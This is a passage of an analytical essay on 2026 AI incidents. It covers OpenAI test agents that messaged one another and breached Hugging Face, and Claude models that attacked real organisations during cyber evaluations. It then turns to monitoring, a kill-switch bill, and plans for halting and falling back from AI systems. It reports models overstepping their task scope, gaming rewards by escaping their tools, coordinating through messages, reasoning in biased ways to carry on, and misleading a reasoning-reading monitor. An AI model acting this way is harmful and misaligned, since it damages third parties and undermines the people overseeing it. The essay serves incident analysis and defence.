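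The design of the test also contributed. It had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 of them. Some of these were probably impossible, as the test's creators had said some of its tasks might be. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

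(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

When agents could not succeed by honest means, they looked for another way, and they joined the exchange more often the longer OpenAI let them work. The company had also accidentally rewarded such behaviour. When it later reviewed the research model's training, it found cases in which the model had earned rewards by breaking out of the tools it had been given, and this had become more common as training went on.

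The incident was less of an outlier than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents, but these conditions were not independent. The impossible tasks made agents search for so long that they found one another. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents. If, for illustration, each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting such an exchange, the chance that at least one of 30,000 would do so is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or 95 per cent. One agent was enough to start the incident, because others joined once they found its messages.

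OpenAI has since put several independent barriers between its tests and the internet, so that one unknown flaw should no longer be enough to let a model through. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on staff using models to write code, and OpenAI is now extending it to research and testing. In preliminary experiments, models attacked systems outside their task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and tools that customers get. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it means the models were most dangerous during OpenAI's own risk testing.

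### What Anthropic found when it looked back

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the check on 23 July and suspended its hacking tests the same day. Its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that among 141,006 test runs, staff found three incidents in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems.

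In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the companies, it did. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a site, and 15 outside systems ran it before the site's own security removed it. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had noticed anything.

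The first search also missed some runs with internet access and a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found these in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, this second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad.

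The delay shows that a lack of known incidents is weak evidence until someone has searched the records. In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that its confidence depended partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The January incident does not contradict this, because it happened in a test and involved an earlier version. But Anthropic had a record of it for about seven months before finding it.

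Two planning steps had failed. The first was checking the assumption that the environments had no internet access. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the partner's configuration of the environment. The second was setting the scope of a company-wide security drive, under way since April, for which Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The drive covered the company's own computing clusters and staff accounts but overlooked tests, especially those that outsiders ran.

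The other failure was in the choice of tests. Anthropic writes that its pre-release testing now covers these incidents but "did not anticipate them". The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets.

### Anthropic's changing explanation

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Claude had been told it had no internet access and, arguably reasonably, took the real systems to be part of the exercise. The company was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped when it realised its target was real.

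By the end of August, Anthropic was also blaming the models, and in September it gave a fuller account that identified two faults in them. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The second was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

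The new account depends mainly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it could see:

- Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation. Researchers made it clearer that it was not, and its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable.
- Opus 4.7 had known that its target was real but assumed it had permission. It attacked much less often when researchers added hints that it did not.
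- The internal research model stopped in only about 5 per cent of reruns from the point where it had originally stopped. Its good behaviour in July was mostly luck.

The third result makes the incident much less reassuring than Anthropic had thought. The first result is harder to interpret, because nobody can say with confidence what it means for a model to believe something, and Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about it. This uncertainty matters less for planning, because a threat model has to predict what a model will do when it is told one thing and sees another, and planners can test that without settling what the model believes.

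Anthropic also found that one of its own decisions had probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. As with GPT-4o, the approval of people who had tried the model outweighed a faint warning. Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was a mistake.

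The company has since added live monitors that block a model that tries to leave its test environment. Before each evaluation, outside testers have to verify that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. They also have to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The claim had become false without anybody noticing, and a model that discovered this had no instruction to follow. An instruction still applies when the environment fails, just as symptom-based procedures still work after operators misdiagnose an accident.

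### What the companies had foreseen

Both companies had considered that AI models might hack. OpenAI had tracked cyberattacks as a danger in its framework since the first version in 2023. Anthropic had tested models' hacking ability since February 2025 and released its strongest models with safeguards against hacking, although cyberattacks are not among the three threat models in its August risk report.

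OpenAI and Anthropic had also seen milder forms of the behaviour. For about ten years, OpenAI had been studying models that cheat on their tasks. Anthropic's reports on earlier models describe one that used low-level access to look for users' passwords, and another that justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as more severe cases of known faults, not as a new kind of misalignment.

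Neither company planned for an incident during the test itself. Both planned for what a model might do in a customer's hands, and treated testing as a safe way to find out. A hacking test gives a capable model an offensive goal, removes its safeguards and leaves it working for hours, so it should have its own threat model. Mylius's method, which maps who controls what in the whole system, would at least have included the test environment and the outside partner. Britain's planners similarly assessed the risk of a pandemic but not that of a lockdown.

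### A reporting duty that leaves out tests

On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful AI systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing.

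The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also requires a company to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of it. After such an incident the Secretary may order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Four kinds of event count:

- An AI system sabotages an instruction to shut it down.
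- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring.
- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

All four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the published draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach. So the drafters wrote the exclusion before anyone outside the companies knew that a test could harm a bystander. Supporters then cited the breach as a reason for the bill, although Tom's Hardware notes that an identical event would apparently not trigger the new powers.

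The bill's exclusion covers both red-teaming and "other structured testing". A lawyer could try to argue that a test whose agents have reached the internet is no longer red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to take place in a controlled environment.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers test systems by provoking the behaviour on this list, and having to report each time they succeed would overwhelm the government with reports and give companies a reason to test less. A narrower exclusion, such as one that covers tests only while their effects stay inside the test environment, would serve the same purpose.

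That change would cover the Hugging Face breach, but perhaps not the Claude incidents. Anthropic found that its models had pursued only the goal they were given, so a company in its position could deny that any of them had escaped control in the bill's sense. The 15-day limit would not have made much difference. OpenAI published its first account two days after noticing the suspicious activity, and Anthropic did so six days after identifying its first three incidents. The long delay was in discovering the January incident, and the limit would not have shortened it because the 15 days start only when a company becomes aware of an event.

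Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). House Democrats have since chosen him to chair their caucus.

### Copying each incident into the tests

All three cases led to new tests modelled on what had gone wrong. OpenAI now tests for sycophancy and for models that attack systems outside their task. Anthropic has built simulations of its own incidents and of the Hugging Face breach. These tests can show whether a later model has the same fault, and the results so far suggest progress. Anthropic ran each model 150 times in the simulation of its own incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

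Tests built from past AI incidents are limited as a way of finding the next danger, though, because they cover only the kinds of incident that have already happened. The method behind TEPCO's tsunami estimates had the same weakness, since it allowed for earthquakes only where there had already been one.

Anthropic's own results show how narrow such a test can be. When it ran Mythos 5 through the simplified copy of the Hugging Face breach, the model never attacked. Only a version of another model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so, in 38 per cent of runs. A company that had learned only from OpenAI's incident would have tested Mythos 5, seen no attack, and released the model behind Anthropic's worst incident.

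These simulations also have a limit that better design may not remove. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The results therefore show what the models do when they think nothing is at stake, but are weaker evidence of what they would do on a real network. Anthropic says it is cautious about generalising from them.

### What other remedies would have caught

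Three broader remedies would have helped more. The table contains a judgment of how well each would have worked if the companies had used it beforehand.

| Incident | Wider range of tests | Written assumptions | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Probably, if testers had checked whether the model approved of bad ideas | Perhaps, if somebody had questioned whether users' approval shows that a model is better | Caught it within days, but only after release |
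| Hugging Face breach | Probably, if staff had studied what agents do with impossible tasks | Partly, by showing that one shared service stood between the agents and the internet | More than a day before the breach, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Claude incidents | Very likely, given how often Mythos 5 failed once the conditions were right | Yes, because a check for internet access would have found the open connection | Yes with the new live monitors, though a monitor that reads records afterwards missed the worst incident |

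**Wider tests.** More runs of the old tests would have added little, because the conditions that led to the incidents were rare in them. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search were involved in the incidents, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had only a 4 per cent chance of including even one. The simulation that copied the right conditions produced severe harm in four runs out of five. That rate is probably inflated, because the automated tester was actively trying to provoke the model, but the behaviour was still common once the conditions were present.

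Planners could therefore list the conditions that a test takes for granted and vary them, such as whether the task has a solution, whether the environment is really sealed, whether the agent is alone, and how long it may work. Ten yes-or-no conditions have about a thousand combinations, too many to try. But six well-chosen tests are enough to cover every pair of conditions in all four combinations of yes and no, because each test covers 45 pairs at once. Each of the six would need many runs, and they could still miss dangers that arise only when three conditions occur together. By OpenAI's account, the Hugging Face breach was one of these, although long runs on impossible tasks were already enough to make agents probe their surroundings.

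Varying the test conditions can also expose models that nobody suspected. Anthropic gave its models ordinary programming work that they could not finish without crossing the boundary of their test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model that was not involved in the four incidents, tried to cross it in 70 per cent of runs, more often than Mythos 5 did. Thinking of the conditions is still the hard part, and a list drawn up in 2025 might not have included agents that leave messages for one another.

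Writing down assumptions and asking how each one is known is the easiest remedy, and it would have been the most effective against the Claude incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anyone who had written down "these machines cannot reach the internet" and asked how the company knew would have had to check, and could have done so by trying to open a web page from one of the machines.

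It would have helped less at OpenAI, where the environment was closed and the agents found a flaw that no one knew about and so no one could have checked for. Staff could still have asked what would stop the agents if the barrier failed, as Dewar and colleagues' fifth step requires. Before July, very little would have. For GPT-4o, the doubtful assumption was that a model users prefer is a better one. Some people at OpenAI already doubted it but, like the staff officers who expected disorder in Iraq, they did not prevail.

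Both companies have replayed their incidents through their new live monitors. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic says its monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. The companies ran these tests themselves on events they had already studied, and OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight has improved its searches. The monitors will probably do worse on something unfamiliar.

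Anthropic found that a monitor reviewing records after the fact flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this. When researchers hid the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A monitor that reads a model's explanations can repeat the model's mistakes, so it is safer to run a second one that sees only what the model does.

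False alarms limit what monitoring can do in hacking tests. The filters that protect Anthropic's released models would have blocked the first three incidents, but they flagged more than 40 per cent of the steps in each. Because a single flag ends a session, no hacking test could finish with these filters on. Monitors for tests need a written statement of which targets are allowed, so that they block only attacks on other targets.

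Monitoring also helps only if somebody acts on it. The security tool correctly raised the alarm on 27 June, eleven days before the agents began the activity that ended in the breach. The responders investigated, identified the cause correctly, and let the test continue.

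## Writing fallback plans for AI incidents nobody foresaw

The OpenAI staff who let the hacking test continue on 27 June had found the cause of the alert, but nobody had decided what kind of behaviour should make them stop. A fallback plan specifies that in advance, along with who may stop the system, what evidence to save, what to run instead, whom to tell, and when to switch the system back on. Planners don't know what the system will do wrong, so most of the plan can start from what staff observe, as a nuclear plant's symptom-based procedures do.

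### What the official guidance covers

The most detailed American advice is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026, after the summer's break-ins. It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA helps defend the country's networks. The judgments about each stage in the table's last column do not come from the agencies.

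| Stage | Key practices | Do staff need a described scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Partly. Drills and automatic responses need one, but limiting an agent's access does not |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Only to test the monitors, which takes examples of what they should catch |
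| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | No |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Partly, because testers must choose which escapes to attempt |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | No, though legal duties depend on the kind of event |

Under the first practice, the agencies recommend that a company write a policy with intended responses to "defined scenarios" and automate its enforcement. They also recommend that the company be able to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly after any incident or near-miss. The automated policy will be faster when an event matches a scenario, but the company needs the general mechanism when it doesn't. A company with only the policy would be in the position of the operators at Three Mile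 Island, whose instructions were good but covered other accidents.

In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published emergency-response guidance for generative AI services such as chatbots. The guidance sorts incidents by type and grades them by severity. Staff can grade an unforeseen incident because they can usually see how many people it affects. Sorting it by type is harder in the first hour, when several types may fit.

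### The signs that start the plan

The American definition of an AI control incident has the same difficulty. An event counts only if the agent acted without direction from its operator or an attacker. If an attacker plants an instruction in a document and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as directed. This is sensible for classifying incidents afterwards, but staff can't use it to trigger a plan, because they would have to establish the cause before they knew whether the plan applied.

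Planners can write the trigger as a list of things somebody could see on a screen or hear on the phone, for example:

- an agent contacts a system that is not on its list;
- an agent uses a login that nobody gave it;
- agents that should work separately exchange messages;
- an agent keeps working after an order to stop;
- an outsider reports unexpected activity from the company's computers.

The last sign is easy to forget. The agencies recommend a channel for affected outsiders to send reports, and OpenAI says it may learn of an incident from user complaints, regulators or the press, as well as from its own monitors and employees.

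Governments have no comparable list. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report on AI systems that escape human oversight, found no clear threshold at which such an incident should set off an emergency response and no consensus on the best warning signs. The American agencies have also left part of this question open, listing severity scores for incidents among the areas for future work.

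### Who may halt a system without asking

The public summary of OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan covers detection, severity, root-cause investigation and reports to the authorities, but does not name anyone who may order a halt. The rules OpenAI announced in August 2026 are more useful here, because their 30-minute limit on clearing a serious alert puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

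Under the August rules, an agent could still carry on for an hour after OpenAI's monitors pick something up, even if everyone complies. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 minutes to clear it.

A company could close most of that gap by letting the person on call stop the system at once and explain later. The usual objection is that false alarms would stop work constantly, and whether that matters depends on the costs. Suppose halting an agent for a morning costs $5,000, and letting a real leak continue would cost a further $500,000. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, halting pays when

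500,000p > 5,000

so the alarm needs only a 1 per cent chance of being real. If one alarm in 200 is real, the company would spend $1 million on halts to prevent a single $500,000 leak, which is a bad bargain. But it could block the suspicious connection and leave the agent running. If that costs $200 each time, 200 alarms cost $40,000, and the rule makes sense again. A plan should therefore give the person on call a cheap partial measure as well as a full stop.

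CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that US agencies want executives who know the risks to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This is right for restarts, because a delay costs money but adds no danger. But finding an executive could delay an urgent halt by hours. A company can keep executives involved without slowing halts by letting junior staff stop a system and requiring senior staff to restart it. Senior staff would also need to accept false alarms without complaint, or on-call engineers will soon go back to asking permission before they stop a system.

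### Halting

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for tracking and stopping the models that run on its research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it goes down itself. This automatic shutdown matters most in an unforeseen incident, because an agent or a fault that disabled the control system would also stop the agent.

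Thirty-five seconds is about 1 per cent of the hour that the August rules allow before a pause, so any further time saved has to come from deciding faster. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline got limited access to the internet during training. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Then the automatic shutdown failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. If the person who acknowledged the alert had also stopped the run, the model would have had at most 18 minutes of access instead of nearly three hours.

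Since then, OpenAI has begun training its frontier models without live internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An earlier automatic shutdown failed in September, so the new one needs regular tests, and staff need to know how to stop a run without it.

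Stopping one model can disrupt a company less than its managers fear. When OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the increase offset about 85 per cent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Managers who know this may be more willing to order a halt. But if the fault lies in the environment the models share, moving the work to other models doesn't remove the danger.

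### Keeping the evidence

Staff should suspend an agent before they delete anything. Investigators need its files, its instructions, the exact version of the model and the record of what it did to learn the cause, and restarting or cleaning up a machine can destroy them. The American agencies recommend preserving this evidence, but they also advise companies to run agents on single-use infrastructure, computers that staff discard after each task, so that agents can't leave anything behind for one another. A company that follows this advice may discard the evidence along with the computer unless it copies the records to storage the agent can't reach.

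The copy should be complete enough for investigators to replay the event, as Anthropic's investigators did when they restarted its models partway through an incident. But when OpenAI replayed cases in which one of its models had misbehaved, it warned that the model would not necessarily do the same thing again, partly because models are somewhat random and partly because staff could not recreate the original conditions exactly. Investigators therefore need to run many replays, since a single one in which nothing goes wrong proves little.

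### Going back to an earlier model

OpenAI needed about a day to replace the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one, which was possible because the old version still worked with everything around it. A company that depends on an AI agent can't assume its old version will still work. Over six months, its staff may have rewritten the agent's instructions and connected it to new software, and the old model may not work with either. To find out, someone has to run the older version on current work from time to time.

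Falling back to an older model is not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than the newer Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's tests. A safer fallback may be the same model with fewer permissions. For instance, it could still read the customer database and propose changes, but a person would have to make them.

Replacing the model also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If it altered records, staff need copies from before the first unwanted change, and they may not learn the date of that change until much later. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. By then, a company that keeps backups for 30 days would have only copies that contain the damage.

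### Telling those affected and the government

People affected by an incident can protect themselves only if somebody tells them about it, and they don't need to know the cause. In its first message, the company can share what it knows about which of its computers made contact, when, and with what login, and tell them what to look for. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got past restrictions on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI gave the Australian government no early warning, and the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records, but for three months the Australians had no reason to check for themselves.

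A company can be late to report an incident because it discovers the incident late or because it takes a long time to decide whom to tell. The plan can speed up the decision by listing names and phone numbers, providing a draft message, and appointing someone who may send it without waiting for the lawyers to finish. It can't speed up discovery, which depends on monitoring.

Laws are starting to require developers to report incidents to the government. California's SB 53 gives the largest developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI has also set up its own framework for disclosing incidents to the public. Its first reports, in September, covered six cases of agents acting outside their instructions (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents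 of agents going rogue*). Published reports let other companies look for the same sign in their own records. The best example so far is Anthropic's search of its tests after the Hugging Face disclosure.

### Conditions for restarting

Each day a system is off costs money and adds to the pressure to switch it back on, so it is better to write the conditions for a restart before a shutdown. OpenAI's 2026 pauses show a few ways to do this.

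| Pause | What stopped | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Before July, a model for very long tasks | Staff's use of the model | New tests based on its misbehaviour, further training, a monitor that follows a whole session, and a replay of earlier cases |
| From 20 July | The shared service used to run code in training; two weeks of reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring, with staff clearing each kind of work separately |
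| From 20 September | Training, evaluations, and use with tools of the most capable models | Checks that the fixes worked, and further attacks on the environment by testers |

The most useful feature was in the second pause, when OpenAI handled the restart of each kind of work separately instead of resuming everything on one date. It moved safety research into the new environments first, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when it described the changes in August. Because a fixed date is no evidence that the fault is gone, it is better to set a condition for each kind of work, which also lets the safe parts resume without waiting for the doubtful ones.

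When the September pause ended on 1 October, OpenAI did not resume training the model involved. It planned to start a new run with changes meant to make the model behave better. That is expensive, but it makes sense if the fault may lie in what the model has learned, since repairing the surrounding network would not fix that. Anthropic also paused some training and evaluations, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026).

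A restart condition covers only the fault it was written for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains how the company restored staff access to its model for long tasks, and reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks since. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the same day it linked other agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Both statements can be true because the attack came from a hacking test with its own environment, but the improvements made for staff use had not reached that test. August's stronger isolation did not prevent the escape in September. At every restart, planners could ask where else they run something similar.

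### An illustration: an agent contacts an unknown server

In an invented case, a delivery company uses an AI agent to maintain its parcel-tracking software. At 10:00 an engineer sees the agent sending data to an outside server that nobody recognises.

Under the company's first plan, staff decide whether the cause is misuse, error or misalignment, and then open the matching instructions. They look for an intruder and find that a contractor edited one of the agent's files last week, which might be an attack or ordinary work. The agent's written reasoning describes the server as a test copy, which could be a mistake or an excuse. The model's developer promises an answer by the next morning. At 14:00 the staff still disagree about the cause, and the agent has made 160 transfers at a rate of 40 an hour.

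Under the second plan, the sign itself is enough, and the staff do the following by about 10:30:

1. Block the outside address for all the company's agents.
2. Suspend this agent, and keep its files and memory.
3. Cancel every password and key it could reach.
4. Copy the records, the instructions and the model's version number to separate storage.
5. Search the records of the other agents for the same address.
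6. Hand urgent fixes to the tracking software to engineers, and postpone the rest.
7. Tell whoever runs the outside server that the data arrived, and ask them to preserve it and not use it.

All seven steps are the same whatever the cause, but staff can learn about the cause by doing them. If data still flows after they suspend the agent, somebody else may be using its login. If another agent contacted the same address, the cause is unlikely to be one odd session. Once the data has stopped leaving, staff can investigate and base the rest of the response on what they find.

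| | Misuse | Error | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they might find | An outsider hid a command in a file the agent read | The contractor left an old server address in the settings | The agent sought outside help with a task it could not finish |
| Who has to act next | Security staff, and perhaps the police | The engineer who manages the settings | The model's developer, and other customers |
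| May the same model return? | Yes, once staff have closed the way in | Yes, once they have corrected the address | Not to this work, until it passes tests that recreate the conditions |
| Control incident under the US definition? | No, because an attacker directed it | Probably not, because the agent followed its settings | Yes |

The second plan has drawbacks. If the cause was the old address, the company lost part of a day over a typing mistake. If there is an intruder, they will notice that the agent has stopped, and investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a while. Stopping mid-update could also leave the tracking software half changed, so the engineers need a way to finish or reverse the change. The first plan would be better if staff could usually find the cause within a few minutes. The year's incidents suggest they can't. Anthropic was still revising its explanation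 two months after it found its first three incidents.

### What a hospital or bank falls back on

The delivery company could postpone its updates, but a hospital may be using the model on today's patients. If its supplier halts the model, the hospital suffers the consequences of a decision it had no part in. *AI Incident Response* (2026), a framework from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, has a section on the responsibilities of providers and consumers. The division remains unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a workshop that NIST held in May 2026 for more than 400 people, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects that need more work.

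The best evidence on what happens when a shared supplier fails comes from an incident that did not involve AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and someone had to start many of them by hand and delete a file.

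The hospitals and doctors' surgeries that stayed open relied mostly on older methods. British family doctors lost access to a widely used system for appointments and records, and the health service told patients that practices could use paper records and handwritten prescriptions. In Boston, Mass General Brigham cancelled all its non-urgent operations and appointments for the day. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could measure. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and took longer to recover than most of its rivals, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up with the changes.

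Delta's trouble shows why a plan should cover the backlog too. For example, a hospital department might receive 600 scans a day, and its doctors might be able to read 650 with AI help but only 500 without it. If the supplier withdraws the model for five days, 500 scans pile up. When the model returns, the doctors can clear only 50 of them a day, so catching up takes ten more days. The hospital's fallback plan for those 15 days needs a rule for which scans to read first, and perhaps an agreement with another hospital.

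Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check payments for fraud, and the supplier halts the model. The bank can hold every payment, let every payment through, or go back to simple rules, such as a phone call before any large transfer to a new account. The simple rules will miss some fraud and delay some honest customers, but the bank can keep operating if it has kept the rules up to date and trained enough staff to make the calls.

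The obvious alternative to falling back on older methods is a second AI supplier. SANS, which trains security staff, suggests asking whether an organisation could switch to capacity it controls without having to buy it first. Switching suppliers protects against a fault in one model, but it helps less if many customers of the halted model turn to the same competitor at once, or if both suppliers halt their models after discovering a shared weakness. For the most urgent work, the plan's last resort should be a method that needs no AI.

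The CrowdStrike outage is only a partial guide to what happens when a developer withdraws an AI model. The outage was an accident with a known fix, whereas a developer that halts a model on purpose may need weeks to show that it is safe to restart. If the developer is willing, it can also give customers more warning or keep a restricted version running for hospitals. Customers could ask for these terms in their contracts, and most would find them easier to get before an incident than during one.

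Some organisations may face an incident involving a model they never used. SANS asks whether a company's plan would cover a supplier's test that broke into its systems, including whom to call and what to ask the supplier for. Hugging Face faced a very similar incident. Most organisations are probably not ready for one. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer who advises on data and security, writes in *Thought for the week* that few have updated their crisis plans for AI incidents, although many have well-rehearsed plans for other cyberattacks.

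### Where a halt does not help

Control Room can stop only models that run on computers OpenAI manages. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Some developers publish their weights, and after that they can't control the copies. Somani and colleagues add that outsiders can change such a model without anyone monitoring them. A developer would also lose control of a copy if a thief took the weights or an agent copied its own weights elsewhere, which is why the US agencies tell companies to pay particular attention to channels for copying weights. Planning for a published model has to be done with the people it might harm, who can repair the software flaws it exploits. Cloud companies can also refuse to run the copies they find.

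Speed also matters. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. The Mengesha pilot suggests that governments could improvise only a small part of the response.

Stopping an AI system can itself cause harm. Saul (2026), who leads the Amazon team that helps cloud customers with security incidents, advises companies to draw up a decision tree beforehand that shows what they can isolate without breaking their live services, and the likely consequences of doing nothing. For an agent that answers questions about parcels, the tree is short. For one that balances a power grid or adjusts a patient's medication, stopping halfway may be worse than continuing for ten minutes while a person takes over, so the plan has to describe that handover as well as how to stop the agent. OpenAI expects AI models to do most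 of its security work soon, including defence against other models. If a company in that position stopped every model at once, it would shut down the models defending it along with the one causing the incident.

AI monitors may share the weaknesses of the models they watch. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because the records are too long for people to read. The US agencies warn against depending on AI alone, but do not suggest that people could read everything.

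Few of these plans have been used in a real emergency. The American practices were only two months old in December 2026, and OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule only in August. OpenAI has published detailed timing for only one halt, in September, when the automatic step failed and a person had to complete it. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself and dates from after that failure. Any company can easily check its own figure by ordering a halt on an ordinary afternoon, without warning the staff on call, and timing how long the agent keeps working.
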